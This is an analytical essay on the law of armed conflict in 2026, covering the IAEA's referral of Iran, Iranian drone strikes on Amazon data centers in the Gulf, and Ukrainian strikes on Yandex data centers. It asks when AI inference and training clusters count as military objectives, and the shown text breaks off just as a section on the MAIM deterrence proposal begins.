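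The IAEA no longer knows the size, composition or location of Iran's stock of enriched uranium. A few days before the first war, inspectors had verified almost all of the uranium enriched to 60 percent. In early 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around a tunnel entrance at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of it. None of this proves that Iran has moved the uranium or used it for weapons. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), from an Iranian news site, makes the same point about the IAEA's November report. Bombing the plants probably set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but it also left outsiders unable to account for the material closest to weapons grade.

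### The referral and the failed texts

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia, China and Niger voted against. The other member of the 35-state Board did not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to 24 Chasa's *За първи път от 20 години МААЕ докладва Иран на ООН*, a Bulgarian report that draws on the Associated Press.

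The referral was formally based on the breach found in June 2025, before the bombing. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States told the Board that they were completing a step required by the IAEA's Statute. They also relied heavily on the inspectors' loss of access, and said there was no technical or nuclear safety reason for keeping them out. Iranian officials say the bombing blocked the routes to underground sites, according to Channel 8's *Grossi* (2026).

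The referral will probably have little practical effect, because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called it "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). The United States can likewise veto any condemnation of the attacks. It joined the Security Council's unanimous condemnation of Israel over Osirak, but this time it was one of the attackers.

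Efforts at the IAEA's General Conference to agree on a clearer ban on attacks have made little progress. In September 2025 Iran proposed a resolution, backed by China and Russia, to prohibit attacks on nuclear facilities, but withdrew it before a vote. A year later it called for "zero tolerance" of attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, according to *Iran calls for ‘zero-tolerance’ policy on attacks against nuclear facilities at IAEA* (2026) by Press TV, Iranian state television. Russia's mission in Vienna said the 2026 conference had failed to agree on any of its five traditional resolutions, which guide the IAEA's work on matters such as safety and safeguards, according to *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) by RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency. Governments that could not agree on those routine texts were unlikely to agree on who decides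 whether an enrichment plant is peaceful.

### Exposure without protection

After the referral, Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, complained that Iran's enemies had bombed safeguarded facilities, disrupted the inspections and then used the disruption against Iran. Al-Ahed News, a Lebanese outlet aligned with Hezbollah, reported his remarks in *Iran Slams IAEA Resolution, Warns It Facilitates Ultimate Collapse of Non-Proliferation Regime*. Iran is in effect arguing that inspection exposed the country without protecting it, and it has also stressed that Israel attacked one day after the Board's 2025 finding.

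Iran is right that safeguards did not protect its facilities. Seven that held safeguarded material were attacked even though inspectors were in the country.

The evidence that inspection exposed Iran is more mixed. The attackers did not need the IAEA to find their targets. They hit centrifuge workshops that inspectors had not been able to visit since February 2021, and perhaps a plant that the IAEA still cannot locate. The timing of the finding does not prove that it caused the attack, because a campaign on that scale takes far longer than a day to plan. The finding may still have made the attack easier to defend politically. The inspectors' reports on uranium enriched to 60 percent strengthened the legal argument for the attack, though Iran chose to make the material.

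Keeping inspectors out did not protect Iran either. The bombed sites had been closed to the IAEA for eight months when the United States and Israel attacked again. As long as the uranium is missing, both countries also have reason to suspect any new tunnel, as Trump's threat against Pickaxe shows.

Iran has a stronger argument about what happens after an attack. The IAEA wants it to report which facilities and materials survived and where they are, information that an enemy planning more bombing would also want. Even with IAEA confidentiality, Iran would have to trust that nothing leaked. In November 2026, Iran cited security concerns and an American reward offer for nuclear information, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026). The bombing made compliance riskier but did not end Iran's obligation to report.

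Steven Hendrix, a former US diplomat, predicted in Diplomatic Courier in July 2026 that attacks on nuclear sites would lead governments to conceal more, limit inspections and rely more on nuclear deterrence. Iran's behavior partly fits this prediction. It let inspectors back into undamaged sites but not the bombed ones, as one would expect if the attacks had made it less willing to accept inspection. But Iran would have done the same if it only wanted to hide its uranium enriched to 60 percent, and it had begun restricting inspections in 2021, long before the first attack.

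In November 2026, the IAEA suggested that Iran take "incremental steps" toward letting inspectors return, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The safeguards agreement does not come with a promise not to attack while inspectors work. A government deciding whether to open its data centers to inspectors would have good reason to ask for such a promise, and to ask whether it would still hold after an unfavorable report.

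## Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, struck in March 2026

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterward. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, a legal analysis from that month, describes this as perhaps the first attack on commercial data centers by a party to an armed conflict.

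No special rule covered the data centers, so they had only the ordinary protection of civilian objects, which depends on what the object does for armed forces. A center that runs AI models for an army can be a lawful target, while one that trained the same models last year usually can't. Existing law may therefore leave inference centers more exposed to attack than training centers. A norm that protected inference centers but not frontier training clusters would leave the training clusters more exposed.

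### What the attacks destroyed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power to other organizations. It divides each region into "availability zones", clusters of one or more data centers, so that customers can keep working if one zone fails. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) reports that the March attacks impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain, more than the usual backup arrangements could handle. The drones cut the power and started fires, and the water used to fight them did further damage.

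Accounts of the Bahrain attack differ. AWS reported a drone strike "in close proximity" to its facility, while Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage to debris from a downed drone. Just Security considered it unclear whether Iran narrowly missed the data center or was attacking something else. If Iran was attacking something else, the data center did not have to be a military objective, but Iran had to weigh the incidental harm to it against the value of the real target.

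Three large Emirati banks, two payment platforms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported outages. Government bodies also relied on the impaired services, according to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026). Some of the affected companies had little business in the Middle East and did not know their work ran through the region.

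Amazon's Bahrain region lost a second zone in April, which took the whole region offline. Pattanaik (2026) reports in *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* that the interior ministry described a fire at a company's premises after an Iranian attack, and that a source told the Financial Times Amazon's operations in Bahrain had been damaged. Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that attack and another on an Oracle data center in Dubai.

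On 15 September AWS said it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or only in one of its three UAE zones. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that work on the other two UAE zones continues. Most customers in Bahrain had moved their work elsewhere before the second zone failed, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. But Abuwasel notes that many governments require sensitive public data to stay in the country, so a customer's only backup may be in the same war zone as the original.

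### Iran's changing reasons

Iranian state television said the Revolutionary Guards had attacked the data centers "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence activities. According to Abuwasel, state media also called the data centers legitimate targets because the US military used AI systems hosted on AWS for intelligence analysis and war simulations. One of those systems was Claude, made by the US company Anthropic.

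Iran's later explanations referred less to what particular buildings did. On 11 March an outlet affiliated with the Guards listed 29 "tech targets" in four countries, including sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia. CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare* reports that Iran considered these targets legitimate because of an association with Israel. The Guards described the April attacks as a response to the killing of Iranians, according to bne IntelliNews' *IRGC claims strikes on Oracle and Amazon data centres* (2026). In July they said they had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain in retaliation for American strikes on an unfinished nuclear power plant at Darkhovin. w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026) found no confirmation of this claim from AWS.

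Iran also threatened, but did not attack, Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt computing cluster that the Emirati firm G42 is building in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI and other American companies. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the site. La Opinión's *OpenAI en la mira de Irán* (2026) describes the threat as aimed at facilities with American capital and as a reply to President Trump's threat to attack Iranian power plants.

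The threats continued in the autumn. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give money, land or energy to any AI company "aiding invasions", according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In November Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened American data centers under construction in the region. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* quotes him calling them "the heart of the US economy".

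Of these reasons, only the claim about military AI fits the definition of a military objective. American ownership does not make a building contribute to military action, and damage to the US economy is not in itself a military advantage. Retaliation also fails as a reason, because a wish to punish the United States does not show what an Amazon building in Bahrain was used for.

In the CSIS article, Emily Harding says the United States should announce that it will treat an attack on critical American companies' assets as an attack on the country. That might deter Iran, but it would also help Iran argue that the companies are part of the American war effort.

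### Why a contract is not enough

Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle share a Pentagon contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, to supply cloud services for military missions. Just Security argues that this contract alone does not make every building the companies run a target. A particular building can be a target only if it serves the armed forces or its future military use is all but certain.

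Abuwasel argues, more bleakly, that private technology inevitably becomes a legitimate target once armed forces use part of it. He cites the Spanish-American War of 1898, when the US Navy cut a British company's telegraph cables in Cuba. The company's concessions required it to carry Spanish government messages, and in 1923 a tribunal refused it compensation. But that case was about who pays for the damage, and the Navy had cut the cables to disrupt Spanish military communications. The case is weak support for attacking an Amazon building that may have carried no military traffic.

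Once there is evidence of military use, an effective contribution is easy to show. Just Security says that storing and processing military intelligence, supporting operational planning, or running military AI would qualify. Storing the personnel records of US Army Corps of Engineers park rangers would not, because the rangers have nothing to do with military capabilities.

A strike in Tehran on 11 March falls between these examples. It hit a data center linked to Bank Sepah that held salary data for the Revolutionary Guards and the army. According to CSIS, the strike disrupted military pay, and the bank's online services went down. An army that can't pay its soldiers may eventually fight less well, but an attacker would need to explain why delaying salaries offered a definite military advantage at the time.

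The requirement of a definite advantage is the harder half of the test to meet. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual, as Just Security quotes it, requires an advantage that is "concrete and perceptible", though not necessarily immediate. Backups make such an advantage harder to show. Just Security argues that destroying one of several copies of military data still gives a definite advantage, but a small one that counts for little in the proportionality assessment. This seems generous to attackers, because if the army switches to another copy and loses nothing, it is hard to say what the attacker has gained. Iran's claimed July strike would have been even harder to justify, because AWS's Bahrain region had been offline since April.

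An attacker also has to determine what a building is used for before striking it. Iran could not lawfully bomb the centers to find out whether they supported its enemies, and it is unclear how bombing would have revealed this. Just Security considers it more likely that Iran attacked because American or other forces might have been using the centers.

Under the Pentagon manual, commanders should presume that an object is protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. This suggests that American practice is closer to the Protocol's presumption of civilian use than NPEC described. No attacker is ever completely certain, and how much doubt is too much depends on the value of the target, the chance that the attack will succeed and the harm to civilians if the attacker is wrong. Mistakenly striking a data center that runs banking and perhaps hospital services for a whole country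 could do great harm to civilians, so the attacker should need good evidence.

### What remains unknown about military use

No public evidence shows that the United States or anyone else used the three damaged centers for military purposes. The US military relies on Amazon's cloud in general. American forces reportedly kept using an Anthropic product during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran, and Just Security presumes that it ran in Amazon data centers, though nobody has said publicly which ones.

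American rules make it fairly unlikely that the Gulf centers stored US military data. Cloud contractors must keep such data in the United States or on Defense Department premises unless an official authorizes another location. Just Security doubts that officials would readily authorize one for classified data, but doesn't know whether they did. It also has no information on whether the armed forces of the UAE, Bahrain or Israel stored data in the centers.

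If armed forces did use the centers, they were more likely running AI than storing files. Sending data to a distant computer and back takes time, and that delay matters in fast operations, so militaries try to put computing power close to the fighting. For American forces operating against Iran, an AWS region in the UAE or Bahrain would be much closer than one in Virginia.

Cloud companies seldom disclose what a particular building hosts, so outsiders cannot determine whether Iran's attacks were lawful. If the centers had no military use and were not almost certain to acquire one, Iran attacked civilian objects. If an army was running intelligence software there, they were probably military objectives, and the dispute would be about proportionality. Amazon's customers could not have known which was the case either.

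### One military customer in a shared hall

Governments disagree about how an attacker should treat a building with both military and civilian users. If its parts can't be attacked separately, the United States and Israel regard the entire building as the military objective, so they don't count damage to the civilian parts as civilian harm. The ICRC also accepts that the building is a military objective, but says the attacker must count harm to the civilian parts and take feasible precautions to reduce it.

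Suppose a hall contains 1,000 racks of computers. An army rents 20 of them to run a model that finds vehicles in drone footage. The other 980 serve a hospital, several banks and a public chatbot. Four technicians work in the hall at night, and a clinic is next door. An enemy plans a drone strike that will burn the whole hall.

Both views allow the enemy to treat the hall as a military objective, but they differ on what the enemy must weigh against the military advantage.

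| Expected harm | American and Israeli view | ICRC view |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of the 980 civilian racks | Does not count | Counts |
| Deaths or injuries among the technicians | Counts | Counts |
| Damage to the clinic | Counts | Counts |
| Patients harmed because the hospital's systems fail | Counts if foreseeable | Counts if foreseeable |
| Bank customers temporarily unable to see their accounts | Does not count | Does not count |
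| Loss of civilian data stored in the hall | Does not count | Disputed |

The last row reflects a dispute about whether data is legally an "object". If it isn't, the permanent loss of customers' files in Bahrain would not count under either view unless it led to physical harm. Lawyers also disagree about whether a system's loss of function can count as damage, though they agree that mere inconvenience does not.

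Now suppose the army runs a second copy of its model in another country, and that copy can take over within minutes. The attack would gain the enemy very little. Under the ICRC's view, destroying 980 civilian racks for a few minutes' interruption would probably be excessive. Under the American view, the attack might still be lawful if the enemy struck when the hall was empty, kept the blast away from the clinic and had reason to think the hospital had a backup. If the army rented 980 racks and civilians rented 20, the two views would rarely lead to different conclusions.

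The ICRC's approach also requires an attacker to consider less destructive methods. A cyber operation that blocked the army's access might achieve the same result, and a small weapon might hit only the part of the hall with the military racks. Costa Rica's position would go further by classifying each separable machine on its own.

Under the ICRC's view, an attacker has to count servers that it can identify as solely civilian, so how much civilian customers gain depends on how the operator runs the hall. Cloud operators often move work between machines, so the army's software could change racks within a day. Few racks would then stay solely civilian for long, and an attacker hundreds of kilometers away would be unlikely to identify them.

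America's enemies can also use the broader American view. In an article about data centers in the Gulf, Iran's Mehr News Agency argued that a center whose computing power serves both the economy and military aims no longer has civilian immunity. A government that applies the whole-building view to its enemies' data centers can hardly object when they apply it to its own.

### Running a model and having trained it

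A data center that trains, updates or runs AI for armed forces makes an effective contribution to military action. But according to Just Security, it must be doing this work now, or someone must be planning to use it that way. A center does not meet this test merely because it trained a large language model that armed forces later used.

Bombing the cluster that trained a model would achieve nothing once an army runs the model elsewhere, because a trained model is a file of parameters that its owner can copy. Destroying the data center that runs the model, however, can interrupt the army's work immediately.

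| What the data center does | Is it a military objective? |
|---|---|
| Runs a model that armed forces use in operations | Yes |
| Trains or updates a model for armed forces | Yes |
| Has firm plans to do either | Yes, because of its purpose |
| Trained a model that armed forces now run elsewhere | No |
| Trains a general model that armed forces might adopt later | Disputed |
| Runs models only for civilian customers | No |

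Commercial inference is the kind of AI work that armed forces are most likely to buy from a shared data center. Besides the American use of Anthropic's products, Just Security cites the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200, which reportedly used Microsoft's cloud in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI model, until Microsoft cut off its access in 2025. The Dutch center might have met the definition of a military objective, but an attack on it would still have been an attack on the Netherlands and would have needed a separate justification under the UN Charter.

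Military inference is also more exposed to attack than training because it tends to run near the fighting, so that answers arrive quickly. A training run can take place on another continent. Iran could reach data centers in the Gulf with cheap drones, but would find it much harder to reach the largest clusters in the United States.

Running inference does not by itself make a building a target. A center that runs inference only for students and shoppers is as civilian as a training cluster with no military customers. Inference centers differ from training clusters because their commercial services attract both civilian and military users, and one military customer may be enough to change a building's status. A frontier training cluster could lose protection in the same way if its owner rented it out for inference between training runs.

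Proportionality reduces the difference, at least under the ICRC's view. A mixed inference center may support hospitals and thousands of businesses, and an attacker must take some of the harm to them into account. A cluster devoted to a single military training run may contain nothing civilian except its staff. If both are military objectives, the inference center would usually be harder to attack lawfully. Under the American view, its civilian racks would not give it this extra protection.

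Attacking a training cluster might also bring a larger military advantage, because it could set the enemy back much further than attacking a data center that runs inference. Armed forces may be able to move inference to another region, as most of AWS's customers in Bahrain did, although responses would be slower. A frontier training run can move to far fewer places, because even a developer with a saved copy of the partly trained model would need to find enough linked accelerators to resume. The attacker would first have to show, however, that the training run has a military use.

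### Could "purpose" reach commercial training?

Because "purpose" covers intended future use, training clusters could count as military objectives after all. If an army already uses a company's current model, for example, it will probably also want the successor that the company has started to train.

The answer depends on how sure the attacker must be of future military use. Just Security requires near certainty. Michael Schmitt's standard of a "reasonable likelihood", which came up in the dispute over Iran's enrichment plants, is much easier to meet and might cover the next model from any company that regularly supplies armed forces. It could also remove most of the difference between inference and training.

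Near certainty would be hard to show even for a regular supplier. The training run may fail or outlast the war, or the army may change suppliers. The US government classified Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" while its forces were using Claude, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they would keep using it for up to six months. An enemy that had assumed the Pentagon and Anthropic would keep working together could easily have been wrong.

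It is also unclear whether the military purpose belongs to the cluster or to the model. When training ends, the army will use the model in other buildings, and the cluster may turn to something else. An attacker could reply that weapons factories are military objectives even though soldiers fire the weapons elsewhere. This is convincing if the company is training a model to guide missiles, but less so for a general model that will mostly be used to write emails and code. However, states also accept attacks on mines that supply weapons factories, and an attacker might describe a general model as the raw material for military AI.

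Stargate UAE is a useful test because it is unfinished. Larry Ellison, chairman of Oracle, a partner in the project, has said the completed cluster will be able to connect every UAE government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced AI models. That work is mainly inference, so the proposed norm would probably protect the cluster. Under existing law, Ellison's statement may be an attacker's best evidence that the site is a lawful target, since "every government agency" could include the armed forces.

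The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report, slightly strengthens the case for an attack. According to its anonymous sources, the UAE is considering spreading the planned five-gigawatt campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase, across the country. Facilities with the most sensitive data, such as military data, might go inside mountains. If the sources are right, some parts of the network will have a military purpose, which would support an attack on those parts once the plans are firm. It would be weak grounds for attacking the whole campus, and removing military data from the main site would make that site look more civilian.

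Stargate UAE is also near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Being close to a base does not by itself mean that a data center contributes to military action, but attacks that miss the base could hit the data center. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) warn in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risks civilians face in war.

A norm that protected commercial inference would need to resemble Article 56, which protects nuclear power stations even when they are military objectives. Armed forces would have to give up targets they may now lawfully attack, perhaps in return for limits on military customers. Leaving frontier training clusters out of the norm would not make them lawful targets. A government that wanted to bomb one would still need evidence of its military purpose, and there may be less than there was at Iran's enrichment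 plants. Inspectors there could measure uranium enriched to 60 percent, which had no plausible civilian use, whereas a general-purpose model in training has many civilian uses, even if its owner also plans military ones.

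## Yandex's data centers, struck in October 2026

Between 8 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers owned by the Russian internet company Yandex. Two of them reportedly held supercomputers for training AI models, next to servers that ran taxi bookings, payments and other companies' websites. A norm that protected commercial inference but not frontier training would need a rule for mixed-use sites like these.

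### Strikes on both sides

Russia attacked Ukrainian data centers first. Kyiv has reported such attacks since March, according to the Spanish newspaper El País. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, dates a sharp increase to mid-September. On 23 September an attack destroyed a Kyiv data center belonging to the web hosting company MiroHost. The same day a strike damaged a data center used by the internet provider Utels, and about 100,000 households lost their connection. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026) dates another strike in Kyiv to 25 September, and Tom's Hardware's *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* reports that it killed four people.

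Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, counts at least six damaged Ukrainian data centers. Ukraine then hit five Russian data centers in eleven days, according to the dates in *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

| Date | Site | Owner or main user | Reported AI role | Reported result |
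|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 October | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Two of Yandex's three supercomputers | Fire and full shutdown |
| 9 October | Kaluga | Yandex | None reported | Part of the infrastructure damaged |
| 11 October | Vladimir | Yandex | Yandex's third supercomputer, Galushkin | Full shutdown |
| 14 October | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank, Russia's largest bank | AI hub, still under construction | Bank official said operations were unaffected |
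| 18 October | St. Petersburg | VKontakte, a social network | None reported | Extent of damage not disclosed |

### What ran at Sasovo

Yandex's data center in Sasovo opened in 2014. The company's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, released in 2020, so Yandex must have added the machines to an existing data center. A list of protected sites drawn up in 2014 would have recorded Sasovo as an ordinary commercial data center and been out of date within a few years.

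After the strikes, Russians had trouble using email, booking taxis, ordering food and paying through Yandex Pay. Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, and the devices it controlled stopped working in some homes. Yandex also rents out computing power, and its cloud division had about 64,000 customers in mid-2026. According to Antoniuk, the outside businesses affected included retailers, internet providers, an online psychotherapy service and the Russian segment of TikTok. Arbitration courts reportedly cancelled or postponed hearings.

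It is hard to say which of these services depended on Sasovo, because the three strikes came within four days and Yandex has not published a breakdown by site. But TechRadar's *Russian bot traffic decimated overnight after Ukraine drone strikes* (2026) reports that Yandex's automated web traffic began to fall on 8 October, before the other two sites were hit. Some of the company's web crawling, which feeds its search engine, therefore probably ran at Sasovo or relied on it.

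Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centers but not three. It told cloud customers not to rely solely on moving their work between its sites, and arranged for three competitors, including VK Cloud, to take some of those customers. Ten days after the first strike on Yandex, Ukraine hit a data center belonging to VK, which runs VK Cloud and VKontakte. There is no public evidence that Yandex's former customers were using that building. But companies move their computing to wherever there is room, so a site's importance to civilians can change within a week.

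### Damage to AI work

Yandex has not said whether the strikes damaged any of its supercomputers. Mikhail Klimarev, who heads a Russian internet freedom group, told the Associated Press that the attacks leave Russia "far behind in the AI race". Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) makes a similar claim in its headline. Russi's *Data Center Strikes*, originally written for Politico, reports a more careful view from Oleg Shakirov, a cyber policy researcher. He thinks nobody really knows the extent of the damage, but that it is probably significant because two sites were still down.

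The fire and full shutdown at Sasovo make it plausible that the machines were damaged, but they could also have survived in a building without power or cooling. In that case Yandex would lose training time but could restart the machines later or move them.

The AI failures people noticed were in inference. Alice stopped responding, and the Associated Press reports lasting disruption to AI chatbots. Outsiders can see an inference outage within minutes, whereas a training run can stop without any customer noticing.

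The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* predicts almost no effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. It predicts a setback for Russia itself, which would struggle to replace American chips. Both judgments seem reasonable, although the second holds only if the strikes destroyed chips.

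Sasovo was not a frontier training cluster in the usual sense. The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts for all uses, while Vogt and Kollars expect a single frontier training run to need up to a gigawatt. A norm that excluded only frontier clusters would probably have protected Sasovo, even though it held most of Yandex's supercomputers. A government at war may not accept that result, because it cares about what its enemy can build, and the enemy's best training cluster may be far below the world frontier.

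### Kyiv's reasons

President Volodymyr Zelensky described the attacks as retaliation. "We always respond in kind," he told reporters, adding that Russia had attacked Ukrainian data centers and still was. A senior official told Politico anonymously that Ukraine wanted to show Russia that both sides could attack data centers. Politico also described the strikes as an attempt to disrupt military planning and communications.

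None of these explanations mentions AI training. Ukraine may have picked Sasovo for its supercomputers, but it could equally have picked it as a large Yandex data center within reach. The rest of the campaign fits the second explanation somewhat better. No AI role has been reported for Kaluga or the St. Petersburg site, and Ukraine was also bombing refineries and online retailers' warehouses. The Balakovo site, an unfinished AI hub, is the best evidence for an interest in AI, but Sberbank is also an obvious target for anyone who wants to hurt the Russian economy.

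Zelensky later claimed that the strikes had also made social networks less toxic by disabling Russian bots. The missing bot traffic more likely came from programs that index web pages than from fake accounts, according to TechRadar. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting Russian apps and services* cites a report by the internet company Cloudflare that bot traffic had moved to other hosts. Even if the strikes had silenced propaganda accounts, an effect noticed afterwards would not be evidence of why Ukraine attacked.

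### The legal doubts

Joseph Jarnecki, a senior research fellow at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank, told Politico that the attacks probably violate international humanitarian law. He also warned that it would be dangerous for such attacks to become common, because people everywhere increasingly depend on digital services.

Kubo Mačák, an expert on the law of armed conflict, applied the usual test for a military objective. He thought there could be grounds for targeting a data center if the attacker knew it stored military intelligence or ran AI tools for armed forces. Hosting trolls or bot farms that try to influence foreign elections would not be enough, he said in a fuller version of the Politico article, which the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 published. Zelensky's point about bots therefore does not help Ukraine's legal case.

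Russia's earlier attacks would not justify the strike on Sasovo either, if the data center there was a civilian object. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to Additional Protocol I, which forbids attacks on civilian objects as reprisals. Ukraine would not need to justify the strike as retaliation if the data center was a military objective.

Ukraine's better argument is that the sites served the Russian armed forces, as the reference to military planning and communications implies. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, written after the attacks on Amazon in the Gulf, accepts that striking a data center that does both civilian and military work "can make strategic sense". Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, so the armed forces have few foreign alternatives. But Ukraine has not published evidence that any of the five sites did military work.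 The court outages suggest that some state bodies used Yandex's cloud, but courts are civilian.

Russia made a more specific claim about the sites it struck. In *Russia Just Struck the Eyes of NATO's War Machine in Ukraine* (2026), published by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, military commentator Yan Gagin said that intelligence agencies used Kyiv's De Novo data center to process information and rank targets for strikes inside Russia. If true, that would be an effective contribution to military action. But Gagin gave no evidence, and he said Ukraine had backups in other data centers, including in Europe, which would reduce the military advantage of hitting De Novo. Russia also said that military intelligence used another site it struck, owned by the telecom company Datagroup.

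Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, replied that the country's digital infrastructure "is not a military target" and carries warnings of incoming missiles and drones. These warnings also matter for proportionality, because people may die if a warning does not reach them, whereas most of the failures in Russia were inconveniences.

Most of the reported civilian harm from the Yandex strikes was economic, and the company said nobody was hurt at Kaluga. That makes the proportionality test easier to meet, but it cannot justify attacking a civilian building.

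The strike on Balakovo is the hardest of the five to justify. Because the site was unfinished, Ukraine would have to rely on the site's intended purpose. Sberbank's plan to use it for AI would not be enough without some reason to expect that it would do work for the armed forces.

### Counting the attacks

Goldman (2026) wrote for CNN that physical attacks on data centers are "unique to 2026". Hackers had targeted them for years. In 2024, Ukrainian hackers destroyed data at a center that served Russia's military industry, according to Georgia Tech.

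How many attacks there have been depends on what counts as one. The sites reported as physically damaged include:

- three of Amazon's in the Gulf in March, and at least one more in Bahrain in April
- the Bank Sepah data center in Tehran, hit in March, apparently by American or Israeli forces
- at least six in Ukraine
- five in Russia

That makes at least 16 damaged sites. The total would be higher if it counted repeated strikes on the same site separately, or included unconfirmed Iranian claims, such as the one about Oracle in Dubai, or the telephone and internet facilities that Russia hit in the same weeks. It would be lower without the Amazon site in Bahrain that a nearby strike damaged in March, or the unfinished building at Balakovo. The total gives a sense of how quickly the practice has spread, but it combines lawful targets with unlawful ones, and deliberate strikes with possible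 accidents.

### A red line, or an exchange of blows

A Russian pro-war blogger quoted in the Kyiv Independent's *Why Russia's war on Ukraine's data centers could backfire on Moscow* (2026) says that both countries had treated data centers as an informal red line until Putin chose to cross it. If so, a rough norm existed and then collapsed. But one blogger's claim is weak evidence, and Kyiv's complaints about attacks since March suggest that any such norm was already not fully observed. The two armies may also have spared data centers because other targets were more useful. ISW's Tetiana Trach says that Russia was looking for new ways to put pressure on Ukraine because its offensives in 2026 had failed.

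Retaliation can uphold a norm if it punishes a breach and stops once the other side complies. In his remark, Zelensky did not offer to stop if Russia did. He had called the Russian strikes terror and asked the world to respond, and two weeks later his own forces were doing the same thing. Russia's digital minister called the attack on Yandex "unprecedented" and announced work with the Defense Ministry on protecting its sites. Ukraine had also decided in September to strengthen protection for its own data centers, so both governments are preparing for more attacks.

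Outside governments have not done much to establish a rule either. A senior NATO official told Politico anonymously that the alliance already regards data centers as possible military targets and expects an enemy to attack those in its member countries. President Trump asked Russia and Ukraine to stop hitting energy infrastructure, after blaming Ukraine's attacks on refineries for higher fuel prices, but his reported appeal did not cover data centers. Iran's Mehr News Agency accepts that an attacker must examine what a data center does, then declares Iran's strikes legitimate without giving the evidence for each building. *Iran threatens to attack AI data centers* (Warwick, 2026) reports that in December Iran was still threatening such attacks if its war with the United States resumed.

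These governments still argue in terms of military use, so they have not abandoned the ordinary law of targeting. But nobody involved has proposed a special ban on attacking data centers, and Russia and Ukraine seem to be retaliating against each other without restraint.

India and Pakistan have kept their agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites partly because both are vulnerable. Russia and Ukraine are less equally vulnerable to attacks on data centers. A former head of Yandex's Ukrainian business estimates that about 80 percent of Russia's data centers are in or around Moscow, within range of Ukrainian drones. A representative of a Ukrainian internet exchange says Ukraine's internet is so dispersed that Russia would need to keep hitting about a hundred sites to disable it. Russia therefore has more to gain from a truce on data centers, while Ukraine would give up one of the few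 kinds of target where Russia is more exposed. For a similar reason, Pakistan refused to add cities and economic targets to its agreement with India.

Ukrainian companies can also protect their data by hosting it abroad. Scientific American reports that the destruction of MiroHost's building affected only about one in twenty of its customers, because the company had reserved computing capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia. Russia could not bomb those servers without attacking a NATO member. Klimarev expects the strikes to push large Russian companies to move data abroad as well, according to América TeVé's *Ataques de Ucrania a centros de datos rusos interrumpen servicios*. The ban on attacking a third state may protect both countries' commercial computing better than any promise they could make to each other. It would do less for a large training cluster, which is much harder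 to move.

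## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and other plans that make frontier training a target

None of the governments that struck data centers in 2026 said it was trying to stop a rival from training a powerful AI model. Several plans written before those strikes would make stopping such training a reason to attack. The best known is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes as a deterrence regime in which states sabotage, or threaten to sabotage, a rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Other plans would limit training by treaty and enforce the limit even against states that never signed.

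### Which projects MAIM would spare

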